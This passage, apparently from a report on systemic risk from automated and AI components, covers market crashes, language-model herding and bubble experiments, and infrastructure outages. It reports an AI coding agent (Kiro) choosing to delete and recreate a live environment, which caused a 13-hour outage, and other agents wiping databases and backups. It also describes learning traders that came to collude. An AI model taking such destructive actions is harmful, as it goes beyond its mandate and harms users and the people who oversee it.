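Halts can also cause trouble if they cover only part of a connected market. On 24 August 2015, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The funds kept trading, and 19 per cent of them fell by 20 per cent or more. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders profit from any gap, but they cannot do this safely when many of those shares have no current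 price. FactSet highlights an SEC finding that 60 per cent of one kind of automatic halt that day occurred while prices were rising from their lows, so some halts may have slowed the recovery.

### How much the selling programme explains

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone in the business accepted the official account. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund only placed offers and waited for buyers. If so, other sellers pushed the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

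Other explanations give more weight to the state of the market. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with that of the corresponding share fund may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found that "order-flow toxicity", a measure of the risk that market makers are trading with better-informed people, was abnormal in the hours before the crash. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

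According to the official figures, the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, slightly more than the 30,000 by which longer-term sales exceeded longer-term purchases. Without the fund's sales, and if nobody else had acted differently, longer-term purchases would have roughly matched longer-term sales. But the other longer-term sellers had sold at least 45,000 contracts, about eight times what all such sellers had sold in the same period on the previous days. The fund's selling programme was therefore probably large enough to tip the market into a crash, much as the lamprey may have been in Lake Michigan, but it doesn't explain why the market was already so fragile.

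In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of other traders.

The crash is good evidence that automated components can together remove a market's slack within minutes. But the fund's algorithm followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so the crash does not show whether learned models would behave in the same way. Most of the evidence on that question so far comes from experiments.

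### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding means disregarding one's own information to follow other traders. It can inflate a bubble, because each purchase encourages the next even if nobody has learned anything new. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models herd by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals.

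Hansen and Lee gave a trading task to two Claude models, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. In the task, an asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader sees the previous trades and receives a private signal, white for a high value or blue for a low one, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The trader then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

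In one version, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed, and following one's own signal is always best. The models did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. In the other version, the value changes only 15 per cent of the time. The price then responds cautiously to each trade, so following the crowd can pay. Hansen and Lee's 2026 version also reports what happened in this second case when they told the models how to maximise profit:

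| Share of decisions, second version | Professionals | Language models | Models told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, whichever colour it was | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Made the same trade and followed the crowd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one session the previous trades were four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that it should sell because a blue signal made the asset worth 30. But most of the earlier traders also had signals, so their trades were evidence of the asset's value. Four purchases and one sale are roughly equivalent to three extra white signals, which outweigh one blue signal. The correct estimate was 83, well above the price, so a trader should have bought whatever the signal.

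The result is therefore weak evidence that markets will be calmer. A trading firm has a strong incentive to correct an error that loses it money, and in the experiment, correcting the error produced far more herding than the professionals showed. Some of that herding would move prices towards their true value sooner, but Hansen and Lee note that even profitable herding can increase short-term volatility.

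The colours used for good and bad news also affected the models' trades, a weakness that trading firms might not think to test. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed their signals 99 per cent of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded the wrong way on both signals.

### Bubbles in markets of language models

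Early simulations also suggested that AI traders would be steadier than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a classic experiment that tends to produce bubbles among human traders. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), the experiment used six models, first in separate markets and then together in a market of 24 agents. The models tended to price the asset near its true value.

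Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found a much wider range of behaviour among 15 models. Each of their markets had six agents, who forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. If m is the average forecast for the next period, the current price is

p = (m + 3) / 1.05

The asset pays 3 per period and cash earns 5 per cent, so the asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. If all the agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 200, the price is 193, so a shared forecast largely comes true. An agent that still forecasts 60, the asset's actual worth, then earns nothing.

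Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In the original experiment, five of six human groups produced one. Each model was tested in a market where it traded only with copies of itself. Four models always produced bubbles, one did so in 40 per cent of runs and ten never did. For three of those ten, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at or very near 60.

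The researchers then put six different models in the same market. Only two of them had formed bubbles when tested separately, but about half of the 50 mixed runs produced a bubble. In 12 per cent of runs, a bubble market was relatively calm for the first 25 periods and volatile afterwards. A regulator who had tested each model separately, or watched only the first 25 periods of the mixed market, could easily have missed the danger.

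The steadier models joined in the bubbles because they adapted to the other agents. When Saxena and colleagues put one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent among five agents that formed bubbles, it began by forecasting 60, lost earnings and switched to following the trend. Gemini, which forecast what the other agents would do, earned an average of 536 per period but made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini earned an average of 320 in its own market and reduced the swings.

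In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders chased rising prices and formed bubbles in a simulated market with no human traders. Instructions designed to suppress such biases made the bubbles smaller. This is encouraging for a market where one designer instructs all the traders, but real trading firms write their own instructions and have no reason to give up a profitable strategy for stability.

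### Less herding can coexist with correlated trading

The private signals in Hansen and Lee's experiment were independent by design. If ten firms instead ask one model to interpret the same news, its mistakes affect all ten at once, as happened at the hospitals that shared a forecasting model. The firms are not herding, because each follows its own information.

Research on language models' forecasts suggests that real signals would often be correlated in this way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which eight models' share-price predictions moved together. In another, models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike.

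It also cites a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula gives a sense of how strong such a correlation is. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, then n forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten are worth 1.4 when ρ is about 0.68. At that correlation, a hundred forecasters would be worth only about 1.5.

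Using different models would reduce this problem, but the bubbles in the mixed market had a different cause. Each agent's forecast changed the price that all the others saw next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues from theory that diverse models cannot prevent herding that comes from interaction. It proposes dividing AI agents into groups that face separate environments, or designing rules that keep agents from deferring more to one another under stress. Separate environments would be hard to arrange in a market, where everyone normally sees the same price.

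Collusion is another kind of coordination. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the rewards its actions bring. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, these traders came to coordinate their trades and earned more than they would have under competition. Unlike a herd, they gained by acting together. The simulations show that learning algorithms can become coupled in this way, but not that any trading firm's algorithms have.

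### Calmer days and faster crises

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that AI may dampen small fluctuations while making crises faster and more severe. On an ordinary day, AI traders can quickly spot a mispriced asset and trade until its price returns to normal. In a crisis, a bank must decide whether to keep its assets or sell before others do. Early sellers get better prices, so a bank that expects the rest to sell should sell at once. If AI lets every bank reach that decision within minutes, a central bank that needs a weekend to organise emergency loans may act too late.

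The argument resembles the lake and fishery results, in which control reduced short-term variation but brought collapse closer. It is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives and has not yet been tested against market data. The Flash Crash supports the part about speed, though prices also recovered quickly. Buyers had good reason to return because the value of US companies had barely changed between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon. In a banking crisis some of the losses are real, so a pause in trading might not bring buyers back.

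### What officials have observed

In a May 2026 speech, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that financial firms have so far used AI mainly for compliance, call centres and back-office work (Cook, 2026). She expects later models to play a larger part in dealing with clients and markets. She said AI-driven trading may create risks of correlated trading, collusion, manipulation and greater market concentration, but did not claim that any of these had already caused a disruption.

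Hansen and Lee cite similar warnings from other authorities. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) warned about market concentration, and the Financial Stability Board (2024), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned about reliance on similar models. Dependence on a few AI suppliers would expose many banks to common-cause failure.

The market effects that the Federal Reserve has reported come from people's beliefs about AI. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed: Policy uncertainty, AI sentiment pose financial stability risks* (2025) reports that the Fed's November 2025 Financial Stability Report described sentiment about AI as an emerging risk. Cook gave a more specific example from 2026, when investors demanded higher returns on risky technology bonds after a large AI company introduced products aimed at the software industry. The investors feared that AI would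 disrupt the issuers' businesses.

None of these officials or researchers traces a market disruption to trading by modern AI. Hansen and Lee wrote in 2026 that adoption was still at an early stage and its effects on whole markets had yet to appear. Even if AI had contributed to a disruption, ordinary trading records might not reveal it. Kirilenko and colleagues had the accounts, price, size and time of every E-mini trade, but they had to infer each trader's type from its behaviour. The trade data they list would not show whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model made a decision.

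## Case reports from roads, power grids and cloud services

Roads, power grids and cloud services have no public record as complete as a stock exchange's list of trades. When they fail, outsiders depend mostly on what the companies and agencies involved choose to publish. Some of these accounts are still detailed enough to show how a failure spread from one part to another, and a few involve AI components.

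### Driverless taxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent a burst of confirmation requests that created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

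Each part worked roughly as its designers intended. On an ordinary day, cars send requests at different times, so a limited staff can handle them. The blackout caused many cars to send requests at once, all for the same reason.

Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 300 requests an hour and the cars normally send 240. A blackout raises this to 720. After one hour the staff have answered 300 and 420 are waiting, so the newest request will wait 84 minutes. If the power then returns and requests fall back to 240 an hour, the staff can work through the backlog at only 60 an hour, which takes seven hours. A slightly larger staff would do much better:

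| | 300 answers an hour | 360 answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting after one hour of blackout | 420 | 360 |
| Wait for the newest request | 84 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time to clear the backlog afterwards | 7 hours | 3 hours |

Increasing capacity by a fifth cuts recovery time by more than half because it doubles the slack. But on an ordinary day, the larger staff would be idle a third of the time, which a manager might well see as waste.

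Waiting cars can also cause further requests by blocking other cars. Suppose that, once the power is back, every six waiting cars lead to one extra request an hour. With 420 cars waiting, that makes 70 extra requests an hour, but the smaller staff has spare capacity for only 60, so the queue keeps growing even though the traffic lights work again. The queue shrinks on its own if fewer than 360 cars are waiting, but above that number somebody has to take cars off the street.

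Waymo's account does not show that its fleet reached such a point, but the company did pause its service while city officials were urging residents to stay at home. It had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It restored the service on Sunday, after most of the electricity had returned. Waymo also told Smart Cities Dive that most trips under way when the blackout began had ended successfully.

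### Managing cars one at a time

Bryant Walker Smith suggested several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo published its own. The local power cut might have interrupted wireless communication, or the cars might have rejected the remote staff's recommendations. Smith also suspected that companies in this industry are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's account supports the idea of a backlog but doesn't cover how its staff decided whom to answer first.

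Pictures from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith's criticism is that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company manages each car independently rather than as part of a larger system. Suppose five cars are stuck in one lane and the front car was the last to ask for help. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, no car can move until they reach the fifth. If they answer the front car first, it can drive off and give the other four room to move. Smith marks this explanation as speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it, but the order of answers matters for any fleet whose cars can block one another.

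Waymo's main remedy is to give every car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This could be very effective. In the invented example, the blackout causes 480 extra requests an hour, and if the update prevented 420 of them, the smaller staff could just keep up. However, an earthquake that blocked streets with rubble could cause a similar surge of requests, and knowing where the power was out wouldn't reduce it much. The update also makes the whole fleet depend on the same outage information, so an error in it could affect many cars at once.

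The company is also revising its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, wrote on LinkedIn that the failure had been entirely foreseeable. In a paper from October 2025, two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley and Smith had argued that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Such an exercise might have revealed the shortage of remote staff without stopping any traffic.

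### Data centres that left the grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia disrupted the power grid by disconnecting from it. A lightning arrester had failed on a high-voltage line and created a lasting fault, according to a later reconstruction by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.

Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it several times. This is sensible because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves within moments. This fault persisted, so each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage, and nearby customers had six dips in 82 seconds. Data centres have batteries to keep their computers running through a dip. Many centres also had a control rule that counted dips and, after three within a minute, moved the site to its backup supply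 until somebody switched it back by hand.

Each rule protected the equipment at its site. The utility had not disconnected any of the sites, but together they took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid almost at once. Generators were then producing more electricity than customers were using, so frequency and voltage rose. Grid operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that normally supports it. There was no blackout, but a larger loss could push voltage or frequency high enough to make power stations disconnect too.

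The number of sites matters more than the rule at any one of them. Grid operators will hardly notice if a single data centre drawing 25 megawatts disconnects. If 60 such sites follow the same rule and are exposed to the same voltage dips, they remove 1,500 megawatts of demand together. A similar problem arose in the Flash Crash, when many trading firms stopped buying at about the same time.

A fixed rule, not AI, made all of these decisions. AI is relevant to the case mainly because demand for it is one reason companies are building so many data centres.

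NERC issued recommendations in September 2025 on how utilities should study, connect and operate very large loads. Utilities can ask a data centre to stay connected through a specified series of voltage dips, or to reconnect in stages. Complying means slightly more risk to the owner's equipment for the sake of the grid, and an owner acting alone has little reason to accept that.

### Cloud services that failed from the inside

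Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and much of the internet runs on it. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Amazon attributed the failure to the automation that maintains the directory where programs look up the database's address.

One program draws up plans for this directory, and Amazon runs several others to apply them so that the work can continue if one fails. That night, one of these was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another applied a newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow program then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the clean-up deleted because it was out of date. This left the directory with no address for the database. The automation could not fix the error, so engineers had to repair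 it by hand.

Engineers restored the directory in less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted until the following afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on the database for regular checks, and many of these had lapsed. When it tried to renew them all, the work took so long that renewals timed out unfinished and rejoined the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. As in the robotaxi example, removing the original cause did not clear the backlog it had created.

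None of this automation was AI, and each program was doing a reasonable job. The extra programs that applied plans were there to make the service more resilient, and Perrow warned about this kind of precaution.

A failure at Cloudflare a month later did involve an AI component, though the AI made no bad prediction. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out unwanted automated traffic, or bots. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company constantly updates the AI models that learn from this traffic, because attackers keep changing their methods.

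According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the outage began when engineers changed the permissions on a database and a query then returned duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that the bot-detection system needs. Cloudflare's network distributed the file to all its machines, where it exceeded a size limit in the software that directs traffic. That software failed, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages.

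The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering. Engineers had updated only part of the database, so the query, which ran every five minutes, sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. Staff at first suspected an attack, but eventually replaced the faulty file with an earlier one. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, core traffic was mostly flowing by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06.

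Bot detection was an extra protection, but a fault in its data stopped the basic service too. A system that degraded gracefully would have rejected the new file, kept using the last good one, and detected bots slightly less well for a few hours. The fault also spread quickly because the file needed frequent updates. Cloudflare released ordinary software gradually but sent configuration changes such as this file to its whole network at once.

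On 5 December Cloudflare had another outage for a related reason. It had quickly changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a widely used programming framework. The change cut off 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare now intends to release configuration changes in controlled stages and to test how each system fails. Releasing changes in stages delays protection somewhat. If a faulty change goes to only one machine in a hundred for the first ten minutes, it can do little harm in that time, but a security fix released the same way leaves the other 99 exposed to attackers for ten more minutes.

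### An AI coding tool with permission to delete

In the same month, an AI agent was more directly involved in an outage at AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use to explore their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Several employees also said this was the second disruption in recent months in which one of the company's AI tools played a central part.

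Amazon replied in February 2026 that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, had caused the disruption, not AI. The engineer involved had broader permissions than intended, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. The company described the disruption as limited to one service in one region and denied that a second disruption had affected AWS.

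The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Somebody's wide permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and the deletion happened that day because Kiro chose it. Deciding how much the AI contributed would require knowing how often human engineers with the same permissions choose to delete a running system. People also delete things by mistake. In 2023, contract workers accidentally deleted critical files from a US system that alerts pilots to hazards, and departures stopped across the country, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

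Amazon's answer also leaves open how broad an agent's permissions should be. Companies give agents broad permissions because an agent that must ask before every step saves little time. If agents work faster than people and in larger numbers, an overly broad permission that caused no harm for years may soon cause an outage.

### One router and 17 control centres

The largest of these disruptions apparently involved no AI. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA's contractor L3Harris had been replacing old copper telephone wire with optical fibre, which requires a router to translate between the old equipment and the new. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1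 December that a preliminary analysis had attributed the stop to improper configuration and installation.

A technician tried to install the router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and gave up. He tried again on 13 November and had the same difficulty, because a fault in the fibre line, which he did not know about, kept the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, and the router began flooding the network with messages over the backup copper line. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* adds that an unnecessary router setting, on by default, seems to have contributed.

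Older routers elsewhere could not handle the connection attempts, which reached about 1,000 every four to five seconds. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. In some places the problem affected both the primary and backup lines, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, so the backup did not protect against this kind of failure.

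L3Harris then blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where another router had malfunctioned. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and controllers used them to land nearly 3,500 aircraft safely. The system degraded gracefully in that the FAA halted departures to protect the aircraft already in the air. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) cites Reuters figures of more than 1.5 million people affected and over 18,000 cancellations in three days.

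L3Harris had installed 68 of these routers without trouble, so nobody regarded the Arkansas job as risky. But 68 successes don't rule out a substantial risk. If each installation independently had a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of completing 68 without one. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. Even a risk of one in a thousand per installation would lead to three or four disasters on average, if nobody changed the equipment or the procedure after the first.

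The parties disagree about the cause. Bedford blames a bad installation, while L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says it worked as the installer had configured it. These explanations could all be partly true. Bedford also recalled a similar router failure in 2009, after which the FAA introduced safeguards for changes to its network. He told lawmakers he did not think the safeguards had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight. The FAA has suspended further installations.

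The FAA had begun to introduce an AI-enhanced tool called SMART shortly before the ground stop, and some people immediately suspected it. Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that the tool's maker denied any connection and that Bedford said there was no evidence of AI-related problems. If the upgrade had included an AI component, observers might easily have blamed it for a cascade that tight coupling and a bad cable were enough to cause.

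### Did hurried repairs cause the November outages?

The ground stop was one of about six large failures in a week. Many people suspected a coordinated attack, but *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the FBI found no sign of malicious activity. Another explanation soon spread, that AI was finding weaknesses in old software so quickly that organisations broke their own systems in the rush to repair them.

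Axios, the news site often credited with this explanation, made more cautious claims. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, wrote that the outages were probably unconnected, although the vulnerabilities they revealed might be related. A day later VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, called unintended consequences of AI the most likely explanation overall, but listed several different causes and attributed the ground stop to an ordinary upgrade of old equipment. Their source for hurried patching was a Washington Sun report that banking executives and National Security Agency (NSA) officials had told lawmakers it contributed to some of the outages.

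The explanation fits some of the cases much better than others. The causes below come from the FAA's testimony, Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) and WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Publicly tied to an AI-discovered weakness? |
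|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | An older software bug, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity | No; Microsoft denied any link to AI |
| 13 November | FAA | Router installation on a faulty fibre line | No |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own hardware | No |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | No |
| 17 November | NSA | Patch for a newly announced weakness | Yes |

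For the NSA, the link rests on a statement by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that the agency was patching a weakness researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. The bank executives' reported testimony suggests that patching may have been a factor at some banks too. Nothing in the table supports extending the explanation to Microsoft or the FAA.

Some experts doubted that chance could explain so many failures in one week. One company founder told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared supplier, update or dependency. How improbable it is depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they are independent and average one every two weeks, a week with six or more should happen about once in 1,300 years. If they average two a week, it should happen about once every 14 months. People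 also pay more attention to new outages after the first few have made the news, which makes a cluster look larger.

The mechanism may still be plausible even though there is little evidence about November. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 software weaknesses that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who runs the technical side of a security company, told the paper that emergency patches now enter core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. An organisation that installed 60 patches a month, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, would expect one such outage about every 14 years. If it installed 1,200 a month and rushing doubled the risk of each, it would expect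 one about every four months, or 40 times as often.

Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 is better evidence for this mechanism than most of the November cases, because the company traced the failure to an urgent protective change. Changing many systems quickly is dangerous, but so is waiting when attackers also know about the weakness. AI can therefore affect the resilience of an organisation that doesn't use it, by changing how fast its engineers have to work.

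### What a case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure mechanism can occur. The cases here show that a fleet of cautious robotaxis can cause harm in a blackout and that a model's data file can take down a network. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because journalists and investigators rarely study the days on which the same arrangement worked. Waymo's confirmation checks had coped with smaller outages, and L3Harris says it has carried out similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. Incident statistics can help only if someone also counts these uneventful days.

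The accounts also come largely from organisations with a stake in how their failures are seen. Waymo, Amazon and Cloudflare each described their own failures, and Smith complained that Waymo was not forthcoming enough about what it did and did not know. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the independent board the United States created to review serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. Cloudflare's account is unusually specific, so outside engineers can at least check whether its steps make sense, but the NSA's statement is too brief for that.

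A case also cannot show whether people alone would have done better. San Francisco comes close to a comparison, since Elon Musk said that the blackout did not affect Tesla's robotaxis, which had human drivers on board. Human drivers would not have waited for a remote answer at a dark junction, but some might have driven straight through it. A fair test would therefore count collisions as well as delays, and compare similar numbers of cars on the same streets.

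## Incident counts, accident analysis and expert assessments

Counting incidents across many organisations might show how often AI components cause trouble. In 2026 StackGen, which sells a platform for running computer systems, analysed almost 180,000 public records of technology failures. According to Channel Dive, AI accounted for one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents, and the number of AI incidents had risen sixfold in three years. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, an opinion article by an executive at Fusion Risk Management, gives the figure as more than one in ten reported outages, about six times the 2023 rate.

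These are different claims. A data leak that interrupts nothing is a security incident but not an outage, and if all incidents became more common, a sixfold rise in AI incidents would be a smaller rise in their share. Neither account explains how StackGen decided that an incident was AI-related. The label could cover several kinds of event:

- an AI service such as ChatGPT stops working
- an AI component makes a bad prediction or takes a harmful action
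- ordinary software around an AI component fails, as in Cloudflare's outage of November 2025
- an attacker uses AI

Channel Dive mentions at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which AI agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed running systems. In one case, a coding agent deleted a start-up's database and its backups in nine seconds. If a tenth of StackGen's records involved AI, that would be about 18,000 incidents, nearly all of which must have been less destructive than these.

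### Why the share can rise without AI becoming riskier

If AI is part of 2 per cent of computer systems and later of 12 per cent, and systems with AI fail as often as the others, AI's share of incidents rises sixfold although no system has become less reliable. If AI were now part of a third of all systems but only a tenth of incidents, systems with AI would be failing less than a quarter as often as those without. To tell these situations apart, StackGen would need to know how widely organisations use AI. OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* predicts a surge in incidents simply because AI is widely used.

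StackGen and Fusion both sell products to companies worried about such failures. The count may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to want a written definition of what was counted. The same applies to Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In its report *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026), every technology leader surveyed said that AI had caused at least one outage. That result doesn't distinguish a company with one brief interruption from a company with dozens of serious ones.

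Growth can also distort a count that has a clear definition. The internet-measurement company Ookla analysed problem reports from users of four AI services, and counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

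User growth alone can cause days to be counted as disruptions. Suppose a service receives 10 reports a day for 300 days, then its user base grows twelvefold and it receives 120 a day for the next 171 days. The median for the whole period is still 10, so all 171 later days count as disruptions, although each user is as likely as before to have a problem. Claude's reports were near zero in early 2025 and rose as more people adopted it, so user growth may explain part of its increase. ChatGPT's median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

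### What an independent database adds

The AI Incident Database, a research project that compiles publicly reported incidents, held 1,406 of them by March 2026, according to PPC Land. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. StackGen's sixfold rise over three years is equivalent to about 80 per cent a year. Both counts are growing quickly, but they cover largely different events. About half the database's incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to MIT, whose researchers use a language model to classify the entries. A faked video of a chief executive can do real harm, but it is little evidence of whether a hospital could cope with a failed forecast.

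MIT also reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of such incidents may still have risen if the total grew. For example, 40 per cent of 100 incidents is 40, while 20 per cent of 400 is 80.

The database also grows when its editors search more thoroughly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 entries added between February and April, some of them for events from earlier periods. For a later roundup, an editor searched for older incidents in Kosovo that foreign media had missed. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns against treating its categories as measures of how often harms occurred. Our World in Data presents the yearly totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* and says that they are probably undercounts and may change, even for past years.

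An automated tracker avoids some of this editorial choice but has other problems. The OECD's mostly automated tracker added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) classes an article about a survey as an AI incident because 59.2 per cent of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering, so one entry can represent many attacks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

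The security company Cyera combined this database with OECD trackers, security news and online forums to collect 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* attributes the recent jump in incidents to companies letting agents act unattended, rather than to a new model. That may well be right, but coding tools that allow this were also spreading at the time, so increased use would fit the timing equally well.

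StackGen's repair figures are more informative about resilience than its headline. Incidents at outside suppliers took roughly three times as long to fix, and median repair times for AI incidents had not improved since 2023 in the industries it examined. But the flat median could mean either that repair teams had learned nothing or that they had improved while failures became harder to fix.

### Drifting towards an accident

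Incident counts cover only what has already gone wrong. In 1997 the Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen described how work can become unsafe over the months or years before an incident. In his account, work has three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money past the first, staff have too much to do past the second, and the work is unsafe past the third. Managers push to save money and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, which is usually much harder to see than the other two.

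Crossing the boundary often has no immediate effect, because other protections still hold. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. People responsible for the ship, the harbour and the schedule had made decisions that could look sensible on their own, but nobody saw how they combined.

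An accurate AI component could speed up this drift by making checks seem pointless. Suppose a head nurse compares the arrivals forecast with the ward diary each morning. The hospital then buys a model that makes a tenth as many serious errors, and after some quiet months the nurse only glances at it. With invented figures:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious forecast errors | 1 day in 20 | 1 day in 200 |
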